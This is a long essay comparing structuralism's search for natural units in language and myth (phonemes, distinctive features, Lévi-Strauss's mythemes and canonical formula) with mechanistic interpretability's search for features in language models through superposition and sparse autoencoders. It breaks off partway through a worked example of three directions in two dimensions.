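# What the rise and fall of structuralism warns about finding natural units in AI cognition

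## What it means for a unit to be natural

Structuralism was a research programme that explained languages, kinship systems, myths and literary works by the relations between units in a system. It took shape in European linguistics in the decades after Ferdinand de Saussure's *Course in General Linguistics* (1916) and reached anthropology in the 1940s, and its prestige peaked in the 1960s. By then Noam Chomsky's generative grammar had already replaced it as the leading approach in American linguistics. During the 1970s it lost ground in the other fields too, as critics came to suspect that analysts had imposed the units on their material.

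Mechanistic interpretability is a much younger field that studies artificial neural networks. The inner workings of a large language model come from training rather than design, and researchers then try to find out what they do. They usually begin by breaking the network into parts. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review by 29 researchers, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues ask how best to carve a network "at its joints".

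A natural unit is a part that a system really has, rather than one that is only convenient for describing it. The bones of a hand are natural units, while the squares of a map grid are useful but don't match any divisions in the land. Searching for natural units assumes that the system has them. Many structuralists believed they had found natural units in language and culture, and some interpretability researchers believe they are finding them in language models. Hardly anyone has compared the two efforts in print, so most links between them have to be argued for rather than cited.

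### The phoneme and the substitution test

The great success of structuralism was the phoneme, the smallest unit of sound that can change one word into another in a given language. Linguists find phonemes by replacing a sound in a word and asking a speaker whether it is still the same word. Replacing the first sound of the English word "pin" with a "b" gives "bin", a different word, so /p/ and /b/ are separate phonemes in English. Holding the final "n" of "pin" for twice as long sounds odd, but the word is still "pin". That difference in length doesn't distinguish any words in English, so a list of English phonemes can ignore it.

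The Russian linguist Nikolai Trubetzkoy, a leading figure in the Prague Linguistic Circle, gave the procedure its classic form in a book published in 1939, a year after his death. Anderson (2021) describes the steps in *Phonology in the Twentieth Century*. Two stretches of sound are opposed if exchanging them gives a different word, or no word at all. Replacing the first -o- in "phonological" with -re- gives "phrenological", so -o- and -re- are both units of some size. The pair "Fred" and "fraud" shows that -re- divides into two pieces. A piece that no other pair of words can split is a phoneme.

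The test is strong because speakers, rather than the analyst, judge the result. Any English speaker can confirm that "pin" and "bin" are different words without having heard of phonemes or caring how the analysis comes out.

The speaker can confirm that two words differ, but this doesn't establish the linguist's further conclusion that "pin" contains a unit /p/ that recurs at the end of "lip". The American linguist W. Freeman Twaddell raised this objection in 1935. In Anderson's account, Twaddell held that it is whole words that contrast, and that linguists can't justifiably infer from these differences a stock of atoms that make up the words. He considered phonemes useful fictions. Few of his colleagues followed him, but his monograph made them more careful for some years.

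### Units made of differences

Twaddell regarded himself as a follower of Saussure, with some justification. For Saussure, a linguistic sign joins a concept to a sound-image, which is the impression a sound leaves in the mind. The sound-image is distinct from the physical sound, since people can talk to themselves without moving their lips. In his view, neither the concept nor the sound-image exists before the language does. French uses "veau" for both calf and veal, and English uses "chair" for what French divides into "chaise" and "fauteuil". A word's meaning depends on the other words in the language. Saussure wrote that a language has "only differences without positive terms", as translated in Joseph's (2012) biography.

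On Trubetzkoy's principles, the description of a sound depends on which other sounds the language has. English speakers make /t/ and /k/ in much the same way, by blocking the air completely and then releasing it. Yet only /t/ counts as a "stop" in the system of English, because English also has /s/, made at nearly the same place without a complete block. English has no such partner for /k/, though Scots does, in the last sound of "loch". If English acquired that sound, the description of /k/ would have to change, even though speakers would still pronounce /k/ the same way.

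Anderson reads Saussure as far more reserved than his many successors who took these ideas as a theory of natural units. On this reading, Saussure thought that the same facts might allow many analyses, each with its own units, and that no unit existed before the analysis that produced it. For example, he treated whole words as real, but a prefix such as "re-" as only a name for the relation between words with it and words without it.

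### Distinctive features and binary oppositions

Roman Jakobson, Trubetzkoy's closest collaborator, proposed units smaller than the phoneme and was more willing to claim that they were real. He treated each phoneme as a bundle of distinctive features, which are properties that distinguish one phoneme from another. For example, voicing, the vibration of the vocal cords, distinguishes /b/ from /p/. Jakobson held that these features, not phonemes, were the basic units of sound, that all languages drew them from one short list, and that each was a binary opposition, a contrast between two terms.

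The place in the mouth where a speaker forms a consonant looked like an obvious exception, since it seems to be a scale with at least four positions. In 1938 Jakobson proposed replacing it with two yes-or-no choices. The first is whether the mouth forms one large cavity, with a low resonance ("grave"), or two smaller ones, with a higher resonance ("acute"). The second is whether the narrowing is towards the front ("diffuse") or further back ("compact").

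| | Diffuse | Compact |
|---|---|---|
| **Grave** | made with the lips, as /p/ | made at the soft palate, as /k/ |
| **Acute** | made at the teeth, as /t/ | made at the hard palate |

Trubetzkoy seems never to have accepted this, and vowels posed more problems. High, middle and low vowels differ along one dimension with three values, and at one point Jakobson allowed a three-valued feature for them. Most versions of his system instead split the compact/diffuse contrast into two features and describe a middle vowel as neither compact nor diffuse. But any three-way contrast can be split this way, so the split is poor evidence that the contrast was binary all along. Jakobson also appealed to biology, since nerve cells seem to be either on or off, but Anderson points out that the muscles that produce speech don't work that way.

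Jakobson spent part of the Second World War in New York, where he taught at a French university in exile and got to know another refugee, the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss. Jakobson's distinctive features deeply impressed him. In *Structural Anthropology*, Lévi-Strauss (1958) wrote that a scientific analysis should be "real, simplifying, and explanatory", and he thought that distinctive features met all three criteria. In his view, they existed in the mind, in the body and in the sound wave, they were fewer than the phonemes they made up, and a linguist could use them to rebuild the whole system.

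Lévi-Strauss also saw how the method could go wrong outside linguistics. If the word "father" were split into values for sex, generation, relative age and so on, as linguists split a consonant into features, he thought the result would be more abstract than the original words and harder to interpret than the raw data. He still divided myths into units of their own, later called mythemes, and looked for oppositions everywhere in culture. Briggs and Meyer, in *Structuralism*, an introduction for students, list raw and cooked, male and female, and hot and cold among the pairs, and trace the idea of such oppositions to the Prague linguists.

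### Activations and features in a language model

A language model takes in text as a series of short pieces and passes each piece through a stack of layers. At every layer it produces an activation, which is a list of numbers, often several thousand of them. Just as two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper, several thousand fix a point in a space with that many dimensions, and the same geometry applies. A direction in that space describes how the numbers change in moving from one point to another. For example, one number might rise a little while another falls by twice as much and a third stays the same.

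Individual neurons, each of which supplies one number, were the obvious candidates for natural units. But as Sharkey and colleagues recount, a single neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things, and larger built-in parts such as layers do no better. Researchers turned to directions. They work on the assumption that a concept corresponds to a direction, that the distance along it reflects how strongly the concept is present, and that concepts present together add up. For example, if one direction stood for French and another for legal language, the activation for a line from a French contract would lie some way along both. A feature, here, is a property that the model itself is supposed to represent and use. To look for features, researchers often train sparse autoencoders, small networks that rebuild each activation from a few directions at a time.

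Sparse autoencoder features are quite unlike Jakobson's features, despite the shared name. Jakobson's list was short and meant for every human language, while one sparse autoencoder for OpenAI's GPT-4 had 16 million entries. Lévi-Strauss required an analysis to simplify by ending with fewer units than it began with. Sparse autoencoders fit that requirement poorly, because they are designed to find more directions than there are numbers in the activation. If they simplify at all, it is because only a few directions are active at once.

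The method also largely lacks Saussure's central idea. It treats features as separate items in a bag, an image that Sharkey and colleagues credit to a 1954 paper by the American structuralist Zellig Harris. They add that the features' positions relative to one another also seem to matter, and that the method does not explain those positions. They acknowledge that the field still has no satisfactory formal definition of a feature.

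Researchers can't test activations the way linguists test sounds, by asking a speaker whether "pin" and "bin" are different words. The closest equivalent to this substitution test is steering, in which researchers add a chosen direction to the activations and watch how the output changes.

### Four things the word can claim

Someone who calls a unit natural may be claiming any of four things, and evidence for one of them often leaves the others open.

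Calling units natural may mean that they are unique, so that the material allows only this division. English phonemes do not always meet that standard. No English word differs from "spin" only in having a "b" in place of the "p", so substitution cannot settle whether the second sound of "spin" is /p/ or /b/. The American linguist Morris Swadesh assigned such sounds to /p/ because he judged them more similar to it, but Twaddell answered that just as many phonetic properties supported /b/. Anderson credits Yuen Ren Chao with the general point, made in 1934, that the same sounds can support several phonemic analyses. For a language model, uniqueness would mean that two careful teams working on the same activations find the same features.

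Calling units natural may also mean that they are atomic, with no smaller units inside them. Linguists treated phonemes as atomic until Jakobson divided them into distinctive features. Phonemes were still real, just as molecules are real despite having parts, but they were not the smallest units. According to Sharkey and colleagues, how to correctly divide neural networks into atomic units remains a central, unsolved problem.

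A stronger claim is that the system uses the units. Linguists disagreed about where to look for them. Edward Sapir placed the phoneme in the speaker's mind, Leonard Bloomfield placed it in the sound wave, and Trubetzkoy, who had begun with the mind, moved it to the conventions of a community. On any of these views, a description could fit everything people say and still be wrong about how they say it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) make a corresponding distinction for networks in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it yields the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful only to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the model's activations at each layer.

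Finally, calling units natural may mean only that they are more than a convenient summary. The average household with 2.4 members is just a summary, because it helps planners predict the demand for housing but no such household exists. Any unit that the system uses is more than a summary, but so are some units it doesn't use. For example, a pattern may really be present in the sound wave while listeners rely on something else.

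### God's truth and hocus-pocus

In a 1952 review of a book by Harris, Fred Householder gave the two sides of this last disagreement joking names that stuck. He called linguists "God's truth" if they think that a language has a structure and their job is to discover it, and "hocus-pocus" if they think their job is to impose a useful order on a mass of data. Anderson suspects that the labels are caricatures. The London linguist J. R. Firth reportedly complained that Householder had stolen them from him.

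Firth went as far as anyone towards hocus-pocus, the view that linguists invent their categories. He was content to set up one system of sounds for a language's verbs and another for its nouns, without requiring the two to agree. But he did require each category to correspond to something identifiable in actual speech, and the analysis to cover new speech that the linguist had not yet heard. This matters for the argument over language models because a description can predict new data well even when its own author considers it an invention.

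Charles Hockett took the other side in 1948, arguing that a linguist's analysis parallels what happens in the nervous system of a child learning to speak, except that the linguist produces a set of statements and the child a pattern of synapses. Many other American linguists preferred to argue about procedure. Anderson remembers a teacher who did not mind whether an answer was right and wanted to know only "how do you justify having found it?"

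Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold what Householder would call a "God's truth" view. They describe features as unseen entities that researchers must "posit and discover like subatomic particles in physics", and they hold that a trained network contains explanations of its own behaviour which people can extract. Sharkey and colleagues are more guarded. Sparse autoencoders rest on the idea that a network stores more features than it has dimensions, and they leave open whether this is true or "merely pragmatically useful". They also say that even confused concepts can help research.

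A list of units doesn't show which of these attitudes is right. Two linguists can write down identical phonemes and disagree completely about what they have written, and so can two AI researchers who identify the same directions in a network. But Hockett could only guess at synapses, while AI researchers can measure every activation in a network exactly and change it deliberately, so they can test whether features are real in ways that no one ever tested claims about phonemes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi stress this access, but they are just as clear that knowing every number in a network has not yet enabled anyone to understand how it works.

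## How Lévi-Strauss divided myths into units

Lévi-Strauss set out his method for dividing up myths in *The Structural Study of Myth*, published in the *Journal of American Folklore* in 1955. He began by observing that anything can happen in a myth and any character can have any trait. He then asked why, if their contents are arbitrary, myths from widely separated parts of the world are so strikingly alike.

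Lévi-Strauss thought linguistics had solved a similar puzzle. Early philosophers of language noticed that certain sounds went with certain meanings and looked for a natural link, but other languages used the same sounds for different meanings. Linguists made progress only when they looked at how sounds combine. Lévi-Strauss accused the psychologist Carl Jung of repeating the philosophers' mistake by giving each mythical pattern a fixed meaning. He was just as impatient with people who read myths as reports on society. If a myth features an evil grandmother, they conclude that grandmothers in that society are evil or, if the facts conflict with this, that the myth provides an outlet for repressed feelings. He complained that "a clever dialectic will always find a way" to produce a meaning.

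### Cards and bundles

Because a myth survives even a bad translation, unlike a poem, which loses a great deal, Lévi-Strauss concluded that a myth's substance lies in its story rather than its wording. Its units must therefore be larger than sounds or words. He looked for them at the level of the sentence and called them "gross constituent units", with "gross" meaning large. He added the word "mytheme" later, when he revised the paper for *Structural Anthropology*.

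The analyst first breaks a story into the shortest possible sentences, writes each one on an index card, and numbers the cards in the order of the telling. Nearly every card links a subject to something the subject does or undergoes, as in "Oedipus kills his father". Lévi-Strauss called this link a relation.

Lévi-Strauss argued that the true units of myth were bundles of similar relations, not single relations. The relations in a bundle might lie far apart in the story, and they produced meaning only together. He compared a bundle to a phoneme that always consisted of all its variants, as if /p/ were the slightly different sounds in "pin" and "spin" taken together.

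He also compared a myth to an orchestral score. He imagined archaeologists from another planet who dig up a library and try to read a score line by line, like a book. They fail until they notice that patterns recur and that notes printed above one another belong together. In his view, a myth is like a score that someone has mistaken for a single line of music. To show how an analyst could restore the layout, he gave a string of numbers that begins 1, 2, 4, 7, 8, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8. An analyst who starts a new row whenever the numbers drop, and puts equal numbers in the same column, gets a chart whose rows keep the original order and whose columns group like items.

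The numbers make the task look easier than it is. Anyone can see that two 4s are the same, but nothing in a story marks two events as alike. Speakers settled that question for phonemes. Lévi-Strauss relied on ordinary listeners to identify whole myths, holding that a myth remains the same "as long as it is felt as such", but he left the analyst to decide which events within a myth belonged together.

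### The Oedipus table

Lévi-Strauss's worked example was the Greek myth of Oedipus, starting the story several generations before Oedipus. Zeus carries off Europa, and her brother Cadmos goes looking for her. Cadmos kills a dragon. He then sows its teeth, according to a University of Pennsylvania web page on structuralism (1997). Armed men called the Spartoi spring up and kill one another. Later, Oedipus kills his father Laios, defeats a monster called the Sphinx, and marries his mother Jocasta. Oedipus's son Eteocles kills his brother Polynices, and their sister Antigone buries Polynices despite a ban.

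Lévi-Strauss sorted eight of these events and three names into four columns. The table below shows his arrangement, with his labels at the top.

| Overrating of blood relations | Underrating of blood relations | Denial that humans come from the earth | Persistence of human origin in the earth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cadmos seeks his sister Europa | | | |
| | | Cadmos kills the dragon | |
| | The Spartoi kill one another | | |
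| | | | Labdacos, father of Laios = "lame" (?) |
| | Oedipus kills his father, Laios | | Laios, father of Oedipus = "left-sided" (?) |
| | | Oedipus destroys the Sphinx | |
| | | | Oedipus himself = "swollen-foot" (?) |
| Oedipus becomes the husband of his mother, Jocasta | | | |
| | Eteocles kills Polynices, his brother | | |
| Antigone defies the ban and buries Polynices, her brother | | | |

Reading the table row by row tells the story, but to understand it, according to Lévi-Strauss, a reader should treat each column as a unit and ask what its entries have in common.

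Cadmos, Oedipus and Antigone all treat a relative more intimately than they should, so Lévi-Strauss wrote that they overrate blood relations. He read the killings within a family as the reverse, an underrating of blood relations. He needed more argument to interpret the monsters. The dragon is an earth creature that has to die before humans can be born from the earth, and the Sphinx is unwilling to let humans live. Since humans overcome both, he took the monsters' deaths as a denial that humans are autochthonous, or born from the earth.

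The column of names contains no events. Lévi-Strauss put a question mark after each meaning and added that the meanings "may well remain hypothetical". All three suggested trouble with walking straight or standing upright, which was what mattered to him. To connect this with the earth, he cited some North American myths, from the Pueblo peoples of the Southwest and the Kwakiutl of the Pacific coast, in which beings who emerge from the ground limp or stumble. He called this a universal trait of people who come from the earth, so he read the Greek names as a sign of that origin. In 1955 he named Masauwu as the lame god who leads the Pueblo people out of the ground. The revised version replaces Masauwu with a different god, Muyingwu, but keeps the label.

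The columns were supposed to form a proportion, as in "2 is to 1 as 6 is to 3". Lévi-Strauss first wrote that the persistence of an origin in the earth is to its denial as overrating blood relations is to underrating them. In the next paragraph he reversed one side, writing that overrating is to underrating as the attempt to escape the earth is to the impossibility of succeeding, which puts denial where persistence had been. The same reversal would make the numerical example false, since 2 is not to 1 as 3 is to 6. His two versions agree only if "is to" means "is the opposite of", and then the proportion claims only that the table contains two pairs of opposites.

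From this he argued that the myth deals with a conflict between a culture's belief that humans come from the earth and its knowledge that every child comes from a man and a woman. People cannot reconcile the two, but the myth gives them "a kind of logical tool" by linking the question of whether humans are born from one or from two to the question of whether they are born from different or from same. The story also contains a conflict over kinship, which its characters both overvalue and undervalue. Because the two conflicts have a similar structure, social life seems to confirm the belief about the earth even though experience contradicts it, and he concluded, "Hence cosmology is true".

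Lévi-Strauss asked his readers to suppose "for the sake of argument" that his arrangement was the best one, and he granted that a specialist in Greek mythology could certainly improve it. In 1955 he admitted that the myth survives only in late, literary forms, but promised that this would strengthen the demonstration. By the revised version he had changed his mind. He called the use of the technique on Oedipus "probably not legitimate" and compared himself to a street peddler who shows onlookers how a mechanical toy works. A note adds that he had treated the myth "in arbitrary fashion". The labels still drew heavy criticism. But if the table is only an illustration, evidence that its columns are natural units has to come from elsewhere.

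### Three checks

Lévi-Strauss had no rule for finding the right columns. He recommended trial and error, checked against three principles of structural analysis. An analysis should explain economically, have unity of solution, and allow the analyst to reconstruct the whole from a fragment and later stages from earlier ones. He did not define unity of solution, but it presumably means that one solution should cover all the material, instead of a separate explanation for each episode.

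Lévi-Strauss's table has eleven entries, five of them killings, which he split between two columns. A single column for killing would be simpler, so the principle of economy does not lead to his table. According to the Pennsylvania page, he divided the killings because the characters kill either close relatives or monsters, the beings most like themselves and those least like them. That is a sensible reason, but it comes from the search for oppositions.

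Reconstruction is a much harder test, because a wrong analysis should fail it. Lévi-Strauss did not try it on Oedipus, although he did consider Jocasta's suicide and Oedipus's blinding of himself, two episodes missing from the earliest versions. He placed the suicide with the slain monsters, as a case of self-destruction, and the blinding with the names that suggest lameness, as another case of crippling. Both episodes fit, but only because the monster column now includes an event with no obvious link to monsters.

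The anthropologist J. Patrick Gray offers a better case in *Structural Analysis of Folktales*. He argues that the column of names suggesting lameness explains why the Sphinx's riddle is about walking, when she could have asked about anything. Lévi-Strauss had left the riddle out of his table, but it was already famous, and nobody predicted it from the columns.

### The hidden deck

Lévi-Strauss used another comparison to explain what he hoped to recover. In it, someone who has never seen playing cards sits with a fortune-teller for a long time, recording every session and comparing the records. The observer can see each visitor's age, sex and social position, just as an anthropologist knows something about each society that tells a myth. According to Lévi-Strauss, mathematicians agreed that a bright observer with enough material might be able to work out how many cards the deck had, 52 or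 32, and that they formed four matching series that differed only in suit.

The cards in this story are natural units. They exist whether or not the observer works out the deck, and the observer can be wrong about how many there are. The search for features in language models rests on a similar hope that the models contain such units. But the story guarantees that there is a deck, while anthropologists and AI researchers can't assume that what they study has an equivalent.

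Lévi-Strauss returned to the point in 1960, in an exchange with another anthropologist. *Claude Lévi-Strauss* (Fox, 2019), a memoir for the British Academy, describes how he rejected the idea that a society's structure is like a jigsaw puzzle whose pieces one fits together. He granted that "if the pieces have been arbitrarily cut, there is no structure at all". But if a mechanical saw guided by a rotating shaft cut them, the structure lies in the formula for the shaft's shape and speed, which the player never sees. He was sure that a similar mechanism shaped culture.

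### Every version of the story

Earlier scholars had tried to find the oldest or most authentic version of a myth. Lévi-Strauss instead defined a myth as all its versions together. He counted even Sigmund Freud's theory of the Oedipus complex as a version of the Oedipus myth, on a par with Sophocles' play, because Freud also asked how one person can come from two. The analyst would chart each version and stack the charts one behind another, to read them from front to back as well as across and down.

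A newly recorded version of a myth might upset the analysis, but Lévi-Strauss argued that a reasonably large number of versions was enough. If two mirrors at an angle gave four or five reflections of a room, he wrote, an observer could be fairly sure of not having missed any large piece of furniture. The furniture stays the same however many reflections there are, but storytellers can add new things to a myth. He had acknowledged as much in a seminar report from 1952–53, reprinted in *Anthropology and Myth* (1987), a collection of his course summaries. There he described a myth as an open totality that one can know only by approximation.

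That seminar compared about thirty versions of the Pueblo origin myth, using methods much closer to linguistics than those behind the Oedipus table. Lévi-Strauss criticised folklorists for picking out "themes" and "motifs" arbitrarily, and proposed to borrow a substitution test from the Danish linguist Louis Hjelmslev. If episode A goes with episode B in one version, and a second version has altered forms of both, the analyst can define A by how it changes along with B.

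Three versions of a war in the Zuni origin myth show how this might work. The ancestors of the Zuni, a Pueblo people, fight a mythical people called the Kyanakwe. The versions, published by the anthropologists Cushing, Parsons and Stevenson, differ over who wins, whom the gods help, and whether each side strings its bows with plant fibre or animal sinew.

| Version | Winners | Losers |
|---|---|---|
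| Cushing | Kyanakwe and gods, with fibre | Humans alone, with sinew |
| Parsons | Kyanakwe alone, with fibre | Humans and gods, with sinew |
| Stevenson | Humans and gods, with fibre | Kyanakwe alone, with sinew |

The side with fibre bowstrings always wins, even against the gods. Lévi-Strauss took fibre to stand for farming and sinew for hunting, and he ranked the versions with plus and minus signs. The humans have neither the gods' support nor fibre bowstrings in Cushing's version, only the gods' support in Parsons's, and both in Stevenson's.

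This is better evidence than the Oedipus table, because the bowstrings are in the stories and another reader can check them without accepting any theory about what they stand for. But three cases is a small sample. If each storyteller had tossed a coin to choose the winning string, there would be a one in four chance of the same string winning all three times. Lévi-Strauss reported that he had attempted an exhaustive analysis of the Zuni versions, along with less complete tests on other Pueblo and Plains myths, and that the theory was sound "in all cases". He said there was too much material to go into detail, so readers of the paper had only a few illustrations to judge by. A book based on the seminar, written by his student Lucien Sebag, was published in 1971, after Sebag's death.

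Even at its best, the test was weaker than the one for phonemes, because Lévi-Strauss had to wait for storytellers to swap one element of a myth for another. He could not change a bowstring himself and see whether the war ended differently. Researchers can run this kind of experiment on a language model by steering it.

### A formula for every myth

Near the end of the paper Lévi-Strauss proposed a law to which every myth, taken as the set of all its versions, seemed to correspond. Without the repeated letter F that he used for "function", it reads:

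x(a) : y(b) ≃ x(b) : a⁻¹(y)

Here a and b are terms, such as characters or states, and x and y are functions, meaning what the terms do or the roles they have. The colon stands for "is to", and the wavy sign for equivalence. The formula looks like an ordinary proportion until its last expression, which would normally be y(a). Instead, the formula turns a into its opposite, written a⁻¹, and makes that opposite a function. The function y becomes the term that a⁻¹ acts on.

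In *On the Canonical Formula of C Lévi-Strauss, II* (2020), the mathematician Jack Morava gives an example he calls "hair-raising". In it, x is marriage, a is solidarity, y is rape and b is hostility, and the opposite of solidarity is dissociation. With these values, marriage with solidarity is to rape with hostility as marriage with hostility is to dissociation with rape. The example fits the formula, but the formula gives no rule for deciding what counts as a term, a function or an opposite. Lévi-Strauss also did not put Oedipus into the formula. The proportion he drew from the Oedipus table has two pairs of opposites and no exchange between a term and a function.

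Lévi-Strauss described the formula as approximate and expected later work to refine it. He also had high hopes for it, and suggested matching its two changes to the two traumas that Freud thought a neurosis required, then taking the result into the laboratory for "experimental verification".

Critics later complained that Lévi-Strauss had never explained the formula or even used it. In *Anthropology and Myth* he answered that the formula looked like algebra but was a picture to help readers grasp a chain of relations, not an algorithm for making calculations. He saw no more need to repeat it than to reprint the same illustration throughout a book, but he devoted a course in 1974–75 to demonstrating it.

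Mathematicians have since given the formula a more exact sense. According to *canonical formula of myth*, an entry in the online mathematics reference nLab, Morava's earlier papers related it to the quaternion group, a set of eight elements in which the order of multiplication matters. He read the formula as a mapping that reverses this order. This reading shows that the formula can be made consistent, but only evidence from myths can show whether any myth obeys it.

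### From index cards to four volumes

The paper ends with an appeal for equipment. An average-length version of a myth needed several hundred cards, which researchers moved around on upright boards two metres long and a metre and a half high to find a pattern. Comparing versions took several boards and a large workshop, which Lévi-Strauss called "particularly unavailable in Western Europe nowadays". Once the analysis needed more than three dimensions, punched cards and IBM machines would have to replace the boards. He hoped a better-equipped American group would take up the project.

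Those machines could have sorted cards much faster than he could, but someone would first have had to decide what each card had in common with the others and punch that into it. Decades later Santucci, Doja and Capocchi wrote a computer simulation that transforms folktales, as part of an effort to validate his method. Such a program needs explicit rules, which is an advance on the boards, but someone still has to supply its categories.

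Meanwhile Lévi-Strauss extended the method by hand. In a chapter dedicated to Jakobson, he analysed a myth of the Pawnee, a people of the American Plains, about a boy with a gift for healing. A jealous medicine man bewitches the boy and makes him pregnant. Animals remove the foetus and teach the boy magic, and he returns and kills the medicine man. Lévi-Strauss found a long series of oppositions in the story, such as youth and age, or inborn and acquired power. No Pawnee ritual matched them, but the rituals of neighbouring peoples, including the Mandan and Hidatsa, had the same oppositions in reverse. He counted this as a match, so the units no longer had to match anything in the society that told the myth, and they could match by being opposite as well as alike.

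Lévi-Strauss then studied the myth of Asdiwal, a hero of the Tsimshian people of British Columbia who climbs to the sky and marries the daughter of the Sun. He first published the study in French in 1958, and the English translation, *The story of Asdiwal* (1967), runs to 47 pages. He analysed the myth in terms of geography, economic life, family organisation and cosmology, and found contrasts such as those between high and low, land and water, and hunting in the mountains and at sea. He was still answering critics of this analysis in a course he gave in 1972–73.

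Lévi-Strauss then published *Mythologiques* in four volumes between 1964 and 1971. According to Fox, he gave each myth a number, starting with a story from the Bororo of Brazil, and worked his way from South America to the Pacific Northwest. The numbering reaches 353 in the second volume, 528 in the third and 813 in the fourth, but the total is higher because some numbers cover as many as five versions. He kept his plus and minus signs, added notions such as inversion and conjunction, and came to suspect that all the myths of the Americas were a single myth, retold over thousands of years.

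Gray cites a small example of the reasoning. In a myth of the Kraho, a Brazilian people, an alligator offers to carry a girl across a river if she will insult him afterwards. Nothing in the story explains this odd request. But in a group of related myths, a jaguar offers help on condition that the hero treats him with respect, and in another, an alligator refuses to help and is insulted. The Kraho myth seems to combine the offer of help from the first with the alligator and the insult from the second. This neat explanation depends on which of several hundred myths the analyst compares.

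### Why it looked like a science

Fox notes that in a 1945 essay Lévi-Strauss predicted structural linguistics would do for the social sciences what nuclear physics had done for the physical sciences. Ten years later, in *Tristes Tropiques*, he imagined a table of human customs like the periodic table of the elements. The paper on myth had many of the outward signs of a physical science, including a formula, a procedure others could follow, a research team and a Ford Foundation grant.

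*The Foundations of Structuralism* (Clarke, 1981), a study hostile to structuralism, explains that Lévi-Strauss's followers valued his work because they believed it had ended an old quarrel over whether a science of human life must leave out meaning. Some scholars wanted to treat people as natural objects, and others insisted that experience was too subjective for science. Lévi-Strauss seemed to offer a meaning that was objective, because it lay in the system of symbols and remained when the analyst had set aside every individual interpretation. This promise depended on the units of myth. If an analyst could find them without relying on what any particular person took a story to mean, then meaning itself could be discovered.

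In practice, the results depended a lot on who did the analysis. Gray reports that some scholars find shuffling cards very useful while others "get nowhere" with it. Each member of his team read a myth and wrote comments before seeing anyone else's, partly to stop one person from selecting data to suit a pet theory. Even so, he found that nobody had made clear what counts as a binary opposition. *Mythologiques* counts the contrast between few fish and many fish as one. Fox writes that a universal method must ultimately be repeatable, and that critics often found Lévi-Strauss's virtuosity hard to repeat.

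Fox had seen its appeal in November 1962, when he travelled from Oxford to Paris to hear Lévi-Strauss introduce the material for *Mythologiques*. The hall was so full that students sat on the windowsills. Afterwards he asked some of them whether they had understood the argument, and none said they had, but the next lecture was just as crowded.

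## How dictionary learning divides a model's activity into features

In dictionary learning, researchers record a language model's activations on a large body of text, and a program searches for a set of directions that can be combined, a few at a time, to rebuild every activation. Researchers don't specify which concepts to look for, whereas someone would have had to specify what Lévi-Strauss's index cards had in common before his machines could sort them. People examine the directions afterwards and try to work out what, if anything, each one means.

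### More features than dimensions

A space with 512 dimensions has at most 512 directions that are all perpendicular to one another. If every feature needed its own perpendicular direction, a layer with 512 neurons could store at most 512 features, which seems far too few for a language model. Superposition is the idea that a model stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular. This causes interference, so when one feature is active, others look slightly active too. But if most features are absent most of the time, they seldom interfere, and the benefit of storing more features outweighs the interference.

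This would explain why single neurons are poor units. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. No single concept covers that list, but a neuron that several features share would respond this way.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that superposition can happen. They trained tiny networks to compress the values of five made-up features into two numbers and then recover the original values. When the features were active all the time, a network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When the five were equally important and each was active only 5% of the time, the network stored all of them, arranged like the corners of a regular pentagon. Networks stored the extra features only if they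 had a final step that turned negative numbers into zero, which removed small amounts of interference.

Elhage and colleagues called superposition the "ground truth" of these small models. They could say so because they had created the features themselves, whereas no one has a list of a language model's features. They also thought it "very unclear" how far their results applied to real networks. Two years later, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) still described the theory as useful but not well tested.

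### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

A sparse autoencoder has two parts. The encoder turns an activation into a long list of latent values, most of them zero, and the decoder turns that list back into an approximate copy of the activation:

z = ReLU(Ex + a)

x̂ = Dz + b

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x | the activation, a list of m numbers |
| z | the latent values, a list of n numbers, where n is usually much larger than m |
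| E | the encoder's weights, a grid with n rows and m columns, one row for each latent |
| a | n offsets, one for each latent, which set how strong a match must be before the latent becomes active |
| ReLU | the rule that replaces negative numbers with zero |
| D | the decoder's weights, a grid with m rows and n columns, where each column is the direction of one latent |
| b | m offsets, which give every reconstruction the same starting point |
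| x̂ | the reconstruction of x |

The encoder measures how well the activation matches each row of E, adds the offset, and sets the result to zero if it is negative. The decoder multiplies each latent's direction by the latent's value and adds the results.

Training adjusts E, D, a and b to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible, on average, over a huge number of activations:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ)

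The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its copy. The second is the sparsity penalty, which adds up the latent values and multiplies the total by λ, a number the researchers choose. A larger λ gives fewer active latents and a worse copy. Without a further constraint, the autoencoder could halve the penalty and leave the copy unchanged by halving every latent value and doubling the length of every direction. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, prevented this by fixing the length of each direction at 1.

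The penalty has a side effect called shrinkage. Every latent value adds to the loss, so training pushes all of them down, including the ones the copy needs. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) avoids this with a rule called TopK, which keeps the k largest latent values and sets the rest to zero, so the loss no longer needs the penalty. TopK is still in use. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026), a study of how language models reason, adopts it to eliminate shrinkage.

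Mathematicians had developed more powerful ways of solving the same problem, and Bricken and colleagues tried several of them. They settled on sparse autoencoders partly because these could handle billions of activations. They also worried that the other methods might be "too strong" and recover features that the model itself couldn't access. A sparse autoencoder is built much like one of the model's own layers, so it should be about as good as the model at picking features out of superposition. Lévi-Strauss had no comparable reason to think that the patterns he found with his index cards were only those a storyteller could detect.

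### Three directions in two dimensions

A small example shows how much depends on the sparsity rule. Suppose a model has two dimensions and three features, whose directions are 120 degrees apart and have length 1:

u₁ = (1, 0)

u₂ = (−½, √3/2)

u₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

Elhage and colleagues found that this triangle is the best way to fit three equally important and equally sparse features into two dimensions, so the example is less artificial than it looks.

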